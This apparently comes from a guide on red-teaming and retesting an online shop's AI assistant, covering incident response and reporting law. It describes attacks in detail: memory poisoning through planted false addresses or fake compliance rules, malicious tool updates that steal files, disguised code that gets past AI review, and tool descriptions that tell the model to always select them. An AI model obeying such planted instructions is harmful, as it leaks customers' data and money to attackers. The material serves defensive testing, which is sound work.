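Tests of a single conversation can't show whether memory is safe, because an attacker can plant a note in one conversation that takes effect in another. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker only has to send an email. The email might give a false new address for a colleague. The agent saves the address as a fact, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Across five kinds of agent and four models, about 98% of the planted instructions entered memory and about 60% later took effect.

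*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured separately whether an agent saved a malicious instruction and whether it later acted on it. The attack used four conversations. In the first, the agent read a fake compliance rule telling it to copy all outgoing emails to an external auditor, actually the attacker. The second and third were unrelated, and in the fourth the user asked for a draft email about a project. Of the 29 versions of commercial models tested, seven sent a confidential document to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 more did so less often.

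GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent the document in 40 runs each, but they hardly sent any emails because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong changed the request to ask for an email to be sent, they leaked the document in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively. The earlier results had shown only that the test gave the models little reason to send anything.

Leong also tested the attack after removing the tool for recalling memories. On seven open models, the success rate fell from 99.6% of runs to zero. On three other models, the attack still succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs without the tool, because the models found the fake rule again in the original document. Removing a function can leave another route to the same harm, so testers need to rerun the old attacks after a removal too.

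A memory test for the shop could follow the same pattern:

1. A test customer's email contains a false note, such as a new address for returns.
2. The testers check whether the note entered memory.
3. They hold two ordinary conversations about other subjects.
4. A test customer asks the assistant to email a return label, which gives it a reason to use the note.
5. The testers check where the email went.

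The shop should test the assistant with realistic notes already in its memory. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), correct and relevant entries already in GPT-4o-mini's memory reduced the success rate for planting false ones to 25%. Testing with an empty memory might therefore make the assistant look more vulnerable than it is, but new customers start with an empty one, so the shop should test both.

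### Writing tests for permissions

A change in permissions may make an existing attack route more costly without adding a new one. If the shop raises the refund limit from €100 to €1,000, each improper refund can cost ten times as much. The nightly check of the limit should now request €1,001, and the testers should repeat the refund attacks because an attacker has more reason to persist.

Permissions also determine whose data a route can reach. If a developer lets the order lookup search all customers' orders so that it can find lost parcels, the assistant still has two stores, but one successful attack could now expose every customer's orders. The testers should log in as one invented customer and try to obtain another's address.

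### Choosing which routes to test

Adding web browsing raises the number of routes from 6 to 16. If the shop can't thoroughly test all ten new ones, it can rank them by how easily an attacker could use them and how much harm would follow. The Japan AI Safety Institute ranks its attack scenarios similarly, by their chance of success and their effect on the business and on safety.

The two most urgent routes run from a web page to the order records and then out through either email or browsing. Web pages are a riskier starting point than the help pages because anyone can publish one, while only employees should be able to edit the help pages. Leaked order records are more serious than a leaked discount code because the shop can replace a code in minutes but can't take back a home address.

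Suppose the testers can make 600 attempts. If they divide these equally among the ten new routes and every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4.9% for each route. If they instead make 240 attempts on each of the two urgent routes and 15 on each of the others, and every attempt fails, the bound is about 1.2% for each urgent route and 18% for each of the others. The second plan is better if a leak of addresses would be much worse than the other outcomes, but it leaves eight routes almost untested.

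A cheaper first check is to cover every pair instead of every combination. These eight tests try every source with both stores and both channels, and each store with both channels:

| Source of the attack | Channel for stealing order records | Channel for stealing discount codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers' emails | Outgoing email | Web browsing |
| Help pages | Web browsing | Outgoing email |
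| Courier's website | Outgoing email | Web browsing |
| Other web pages | Web browsing | Outgoing email |

This halves the number of tests but can miss a flaw that appears only with one particular combination of source, store and channel. The testers should therefore add any urgent route that the table leaves out, which here is the route from other web pages to the order records and out by email.

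### Small, partial and full retests

The size of a change to the files is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 legitimate tool updates with three malicious ones, using a score that rises as two files become less alike. The legitimate updates scored from 1 to 221, and the malicious ones scored 145, 156 and 233. A limit low enough to stop all three malicious updates also rejected 22 of the 40 legitimate ones. A limit that let all the legitimate updates through stopped only one malicious update.

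The shop can instead ask what an attacker could newly reach or do:

| Retest | Typical changes | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | A repaired library; a new layout for the chat window | File comparison and all stored attacks |
| Partial | A new source or store; a higher refund limit; a rewritten system prompt; new code in an outside tool | The small retest and new attacks on every affected route |
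| Full | A new model; the first outward channel; memory; an action that no longer needs an employee's approval | The partial retest and several days of specialists' attacks on the whole system |

These criteria give a working definition of a "major update", which ETSI recommends treating as a new version. A new model needs a full retest because it affects every route and may be weaker than the old model on some of them. Fable 5.1, for example, may have been weaker than Fable 5 on some routes.

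New code in an outside tool is on the list because of Kan and colleagues' main experiment. They updated a harmless text-cleaning tool so that it also stole a password file, placed an order or overwrote a document, but left its name and description unchanged. The attack succeeded in 100% of tasks across seven agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the tool almost always returned the cleaned text too. When the update put the harmful instruction in the description instead, the success rate was 20%, because the attack then worked only if the model followed the instruction.

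A model that reviewed the code rejected 98.3% of the malicious updates when the code was readable, but only 6.7% after the researchers disguised the code. Running each update in isolation and observing it exposed all 30 malicious examples, with no false alarms on 30 harmless ones. The researchers then wrote a malicious version that stayed inactive in isolation, and it passed this test. If the courier runs its tool on its own servers, the shop can't examine the code, so it should send the tool only a parcel number.

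### Many small changes

Suppose a team makes 20 changes in a year that each qualify for a small retest, and each change has a 2% chance of introducing a flaw that the retest misses. The chance of at least one such flaw after 20 changes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

Changes can also combine. Suppose the shop had not yet added outgoing email, but over a year let its assistant read product reviews, photographs, suppliers' emails and returns forms. None of these sources adds a route for stealing data while there is no outward channel. When the shop then adds outgoing email, it has seven sources, two stores and one channel, which creates 14 routes. A tester who remembers only the original three sources will write tests for only six of the 14 routes.

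The shop should therefore compare each change with both the latest approved version and the version that last passed a full retest. It can set a limit in advance, such as a full retest after 20 small changes or once the number of routes has grown by half, whichever comes first. Someone other than the developer who made the change should decide which retest it needs, because the developer has a reason to call the change small.

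### The cost of retesting, and ways to reduce it

A product team may want to add a function every week, but a full retest takes specialists days. If the retesting rules are too demanding, a small company will either stop improving its assistant or quietly ignore them. Some developers would rather release the function and watch what happens.

The analysis takes little time or money. In Zhao and colleagues' study, a model first sorted the tools, and people then took an average of 21 seconds per tool to check the result and, later, 42 seconds to check how the tool behaved. Kan and colleagues' isolated runs each took about two minutes and cost less than a cent in model fees. Attacking the routes takes more time and money, but the shop can reduce the number of routes by giving each function fewer permissions.

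For example, ordinary code can take the recipient of every email from the order, so that the model can't choose it. If customers' email addresses are secure, outgoing email stops being a channel for sending data to a stranger, which cuts the 16 routes to eight. If code also limits browsing to a fixed list of pages and never lets the model write a web address, browsing stops being a channel too and no routes remain. The testers then need only a few direct tests of the two limits. Willison similarly proposed that Notion could stop its search tool from accepting web addresses. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins, according to Nolan (2025), in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*.

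In a small experiment in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), attacks succeeded in 14.8% and 9.3% of 108 runs in two ordinary configurations. None succeeded when the agent could see only about 2.4 tools per task, mainly because the tools the attacker needed were usually missing. But when a model chose which tools to offer, it included a malicious one in all 39 tasks if the tool's description contained an instruction to always select it, so ordinary code should make that choice. Lists of permitted addresses can fail too, as in the Cowork attack, where the permitted service also accepted files for the attacker's account.

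The shop can also release a function in stages, first to employees, then to 1% of customers with an employee approving each email, and finally to everyone. A staged release limits the damage while testing continues, but it is a weak test on its own. If one conversation in 10,000 contains an attack, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including one, so the shop's own testers still need to attack the new routes during the trial.

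Narrow permissions also make an assistant less useful. Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* (2025) says that combining these abilities is "basically the point of AI agents". If the shop decides that its assistant must read any web page and write to any address, it should count testing all 16 routes as part of the function's cost.

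## What to do when a test fails

One of the furniture shop's checks will eventually fail. A stored attack may get a discount code, a hash may differ, or the hosted model's log probabilities may shift. The shop can't tell the cause from any of these results alone, and the right response depends on the cause. For example, restoring June's files would undo an intruder's edit, but it wouldn't stop a jailbreak that somebody invented last week.

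### Finding the cause

Engineers can narrow down the cause of a failed test by comparing the attack results, the file and setting checks, and the model's answers to fixed test requests. They send the fixed requests without the system prompt, so an edit to that prompt shows up in the file and setting checks but doesn't affect the model's answers to those requests.

| Do attacks succeed more often? | Do files and settings match? | Have the model's outputs shifted? | Likeliest explanation | Next check |
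| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly | Yes | No | Chance | Repeat the run in new conversations |
| Sharply, on many unrelated attacks | Yes | No | A faulty scorer | Read the replies and rescore those saved from June |
| Only a newly published attack works | Yes | No | A new attack | Try it on a copy of the approved version |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, on a hosted model | A change by the provider | Run the attacks on an older version of the model |
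| Yes | Yes | Yes, on the shop's own servers | New hardware or software settings, or tampering in memory | Reload the verified weights and test again |
| Yes or no | No | Yes or no | Tampering, or a change that an employee forgot to record | Find out who made the change and whether anyone approved it |
| No | Yes | Yes, on a hosted model | A provider's update that did no harm to security, as far as the stored attacks can tell | Search for new attacks |

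Testers can often find out whether a later change caused a test failure by running the attack on a staging copy of the approved version. If the attack doesn't work there, engineers can add the later changes back one at a time until it does.

The table gives only the most likely explanation, and a test can fail for two reasons at once. An intruder might edit the prompt in the same week that the provider updates the model, so engineers should finish the other checks even after they find one cause.

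### When every hash matches but attacks succeed more often

Suppose the shop uses a hosted model. On Monday 5 October its stored attacks succeed in 12 of 600 attempts, or 2%. A week later they succeed in 30, or 5%. All the hashes match, but the hourly check of log probabilities raised a confirmed alarm on the afternoon of 8 October.

The shop first checks for a mistake. An employee reads the 30 successful replies and finds real planted codes and payments to the test account. The scorer still counts 12 successes when it is rerun on the saved replies from 5 October. A second run of 600 attempts produces 31 successes. Chance and a faulty scorer are now unlikely explanations.

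The timing points to the provider because the log probabilities shifted after the last normal run and before the first bad one. A shift on 13 October could not have explained a rise the shop had measured the day before.

The shop can test this explanation by running the same attacks on an older, dated version of the model, if the provider still offers one. If about 2% of the attacks succeed on that version, the newer one is probably weaker. A rate near 5% on both versions would suggest a change that affects both, such as a new setting in the provider's filters. The change could also be in a part of the shop's own system that the hashes don't cover, such as the help pages.

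Meanwhile, the shop limits the damage. Sixteen of the 18 additional successes are improper refunds, so it requires an employee to approve every refund but leaves the order lookup running. It then sends the provider the model's name, the time of the shift, the identifiers of some affected requests and these questions:

- Did the weights, tokenizer, filters, request routing or hardware behind this model name change between 5 and 12 October?
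- Was the change deliberate, and does the provider intend to reverse it?
- Can the shop go back to the earlier version, and for how long?
- Has the provider seen any sign of unauthorised access?

The shop should send the working attacks only through the provider's channel for security reports.

The provider may decline to explain, as Lambda and Nebius did when researchers asked them about suspected changes. The shop can set a deadline, such as two working days, and then treat the model as a new one, with a full retest and a new approved version. If the model does badly, the shop can switch to a dated version, another provider or a model that it runs itself, each of which also needs a full retest. An employee should keep approving refunds until the shop has accepted a retest. A provider's silence isn't evidence of tampering, and the shop doesn't need to know why the model changed to judge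 whether it is secure enough now.

### The order of the response

Most failures call for the same steps, though the third applies only when tampering is likely:

1. An engineer saves the evidence.
2. The shop limits the permissions involved or switches off the function.
3. Engineers return the system to the approved version.
4. They repair the weakness.
5. Testers repeat the attack and try variants of it.
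6. Testers check that legitimate requests still work.
7. They add the attack and its variants to the stored set.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends making forensic copies before containment. These should include the model's raw replies, because the same input may not produce the same reply again. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal, says investigators should secure evidence before they settle on an explanation.

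If money is leaving the shop's account, an employee should depart from this order and pause the refund tool at once. Pausing it destroys no evidence. Clearing the assistant's memory, restarting a server or deleting a malicious email could destroy evidence, so those steps should wait until the copies are made. Engineers should also search the logs for earlier uses of the attack, to learn whether someone has already used it to break in.

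How to contain a problem depends on which part of the system it affects. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests resetting a poisoned memory, isolating a suspect data source or disabling an agent's tools. In its example division of responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers do the work, and lawyers advise. A small shop at least needs to decide in advance who may switch off its agent's refund tool at the weekend.

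That person usually has to decide before they can be certain. Suppose that approving refunds by hand costs €300 a day in staff time, and that a flaw being actively exploited would cost €2,000 a day. Pausing automatic refunds is worthwhile once the probability of such a flaw exceeds 300/2,000, or 15%.

### When returning to an old version helps

Returning to the approved version removes an unauthorised edit, but it doesn't remove the intruder's access. Engineers also have to replace stolen passwords and keys and close the way in. They need to find out when the tampering began, because any version approved after that date may contain it. Undoing one edit doesn't prevent another. xAI undid an altered prompt in February 2025, and somebody made another unauthorised edit in May.

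Restoring an old version does not protect against a newly discovered attack, because the old version has the same weakness. It passed its tests in June only because nobody tried that attack. Restoring it may also make the system less secure by undoing later repairs. For instance, a web server restored to its September 2026 state would again run a version of PHP with the flaw that attackers now exploit.

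The shop needs a new defence instead. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends working in stages, with emergency, provisional and fundamental measures. To stop improper refunds, the shop could start requiring an employee's approval the same day and add a filter within a week. Later it could change the refund tool's code so that it pays only after the warehouse has recorded a returned item.

### Testing the repair

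One failed attack doesn't show that a repair worked, because the same prompt may produce a different output tomorrow, as Microsoft notes in its advice on incident response. Testers should choose the number of attempts as they would for any comparison between rounds of testing.

The variants of the attack matter as much as the number of tries. Someone who didn't write the repair should write around 20 variants, using different wording, languages and entry points, and not show them to the repair's author until the test. If the original attack now fails but half the variants work, the repair is overfitted to the original wording.

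A repair can also do more harm than the attack. Suppose a new filter stops 90% of refund attacks but also blocks 2% of honest emails, and that one email in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 10,000 emails, the filter would stop nine of the ten attacks and block about 200 honest emails. The legitimate test requests should therefore include some that resemble the attack, such as an email from a customer who quotes an employee's earlier promise of a refund.

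The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service gradually, with closer monitoring than usual. The shop might first allow automatic refunds up to €20 and return to the €100 limit after two weeks without problems.

### Whom to tell

The Japan AI Safety Institute says testers who find a serious and urgent flaw should tell the people responsible immediately, before writing the report. Customers need to know if somebody has taken their money or data, or if they should do something, such as ignore an email with a false returns address.

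Suppliers need a report that lets them reproduce the fault, and time to repair it before anyone publishes the details. Some AI companies have no channel for such reports, and many of the others exclude jailbreaks. The shop should find out where to send reports before a test fails.

A public vulnerability database is useful when other organisations run the same faulty software. OpenAI's policy is to reserve a CVE number for a confirmed vulnerability, share it with the person who reported the flaw, and publish it later. NVIDIA argues that CVE entries usually belong to the frameworks and applications around a model rather than the model itself. NVIDIA develops models and so has an interest in this view, but according to CVE Board minutes, the programme's AI working group also traced most problems to applications.

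Few prompt injections have reached the catalogue. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists 29 prompt injection vulnerabilities, the newest from November 2026. Since competitors in the Gray Swan contest broke all 13 models they attacked, the number is probably low because few people file such reports. An operator therefore can't rely on the catalogue for warnings about this kind of attack. The shop has little reason to file an entry for a mistake in its own system prompt, which nobody else uses.

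Regulators have separate rules for different organisations and events:

| Law | Who must report | What they report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours where feasible |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting since 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices on the EU market | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, full notification in 72 hours, final report later |
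| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or as few as two in the gravest cases |
| California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

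The GDPR is the most likely of these to affect the shop, for example if an attacker obtains customers' addresses. All 50 US states also have their own laws on notifying people of breaches. The Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to consult a lawyer because one incident can fall under several laws.

The Cyber Resilience Act is harder to apply. An assistant on a website is probably not a product under the Act, but an app that contains the assistant may be. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw and within a month for a severe incident. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the reporting duty covers products already on sale. The duty also covers flaws in other companies' components, once the manufacturer confirms that its own product is affected.

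A failed test alone doesn't trigger this duty. TechTarget notes that flaws the manufacturer patches before anybody exploits them are exempt, which is another reason to search the logs. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) warns that a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting period, so the shop's support staff need to know whom to alert.

Article 73 of the AI Act currently has little practical effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the article has applied since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems have been postponed. Once those rules apply, a provider will have to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could hinder a later study of the causes. Article 55 and the Californian law could apply to the shop's provider but not to the shop.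 From 1 January 2027, New York will require similar reports within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Measuring whether the programme works

Managers often ask how many vulnerabilities the testers found. A rising count may mean that the system is getting weaker, that the testers are getting better or that they are reporting the same flaw repeatedly. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants complained that duplicates and false positives were adding to their work, and one speaker said that exploitation and repair should get more attention than totals.

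Time to detect is the number of days between a flaw becoming exploitable and the organisation finding it. The first date is often a guess, and the average omits every flaw that nobody has found, so the average can get worse when testing improves. Suppose an organisation found four flaws after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, an average of 25. If better testers then find a fifth that had been open for 300 days, the average rises to 80.

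Time to fix is easier to measure but easier to manipulate, since a team can close a finding by blocking the exact wording of the attack. The average can also hide neglected problems. If a team closes nine findings in two days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days, the average for closed findings is still two days. Managers should therefore also ask for the age of the oldest open finding, and count a finding as closed only after variants of the attack fail.

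The share of findings that recur shows whether repairs last. If four of 20 repaired weaknesses return within a year, the share is 20%. The measured share falls to zero if testers stop repeating old attacks or label every reworded attack as a new finding. The shop can prevent the mislabelling by deciding in advance that the same technique used through the same route counts as a recurrence.

The Japan AI Safety Institute also has testers report whether the operator noticed their successful attacks. The results will overstate how well the operator detects attacks if the employees on duty recognise the test accounts, so a few exercises should use accounts those employees don't know about.

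A small organisation should look at the individual cases before concluding that any of these figures shows a trend. If it repairs five weaknesses a year, the recurrence rate rises from 20% to 40% when one more of them comes back.
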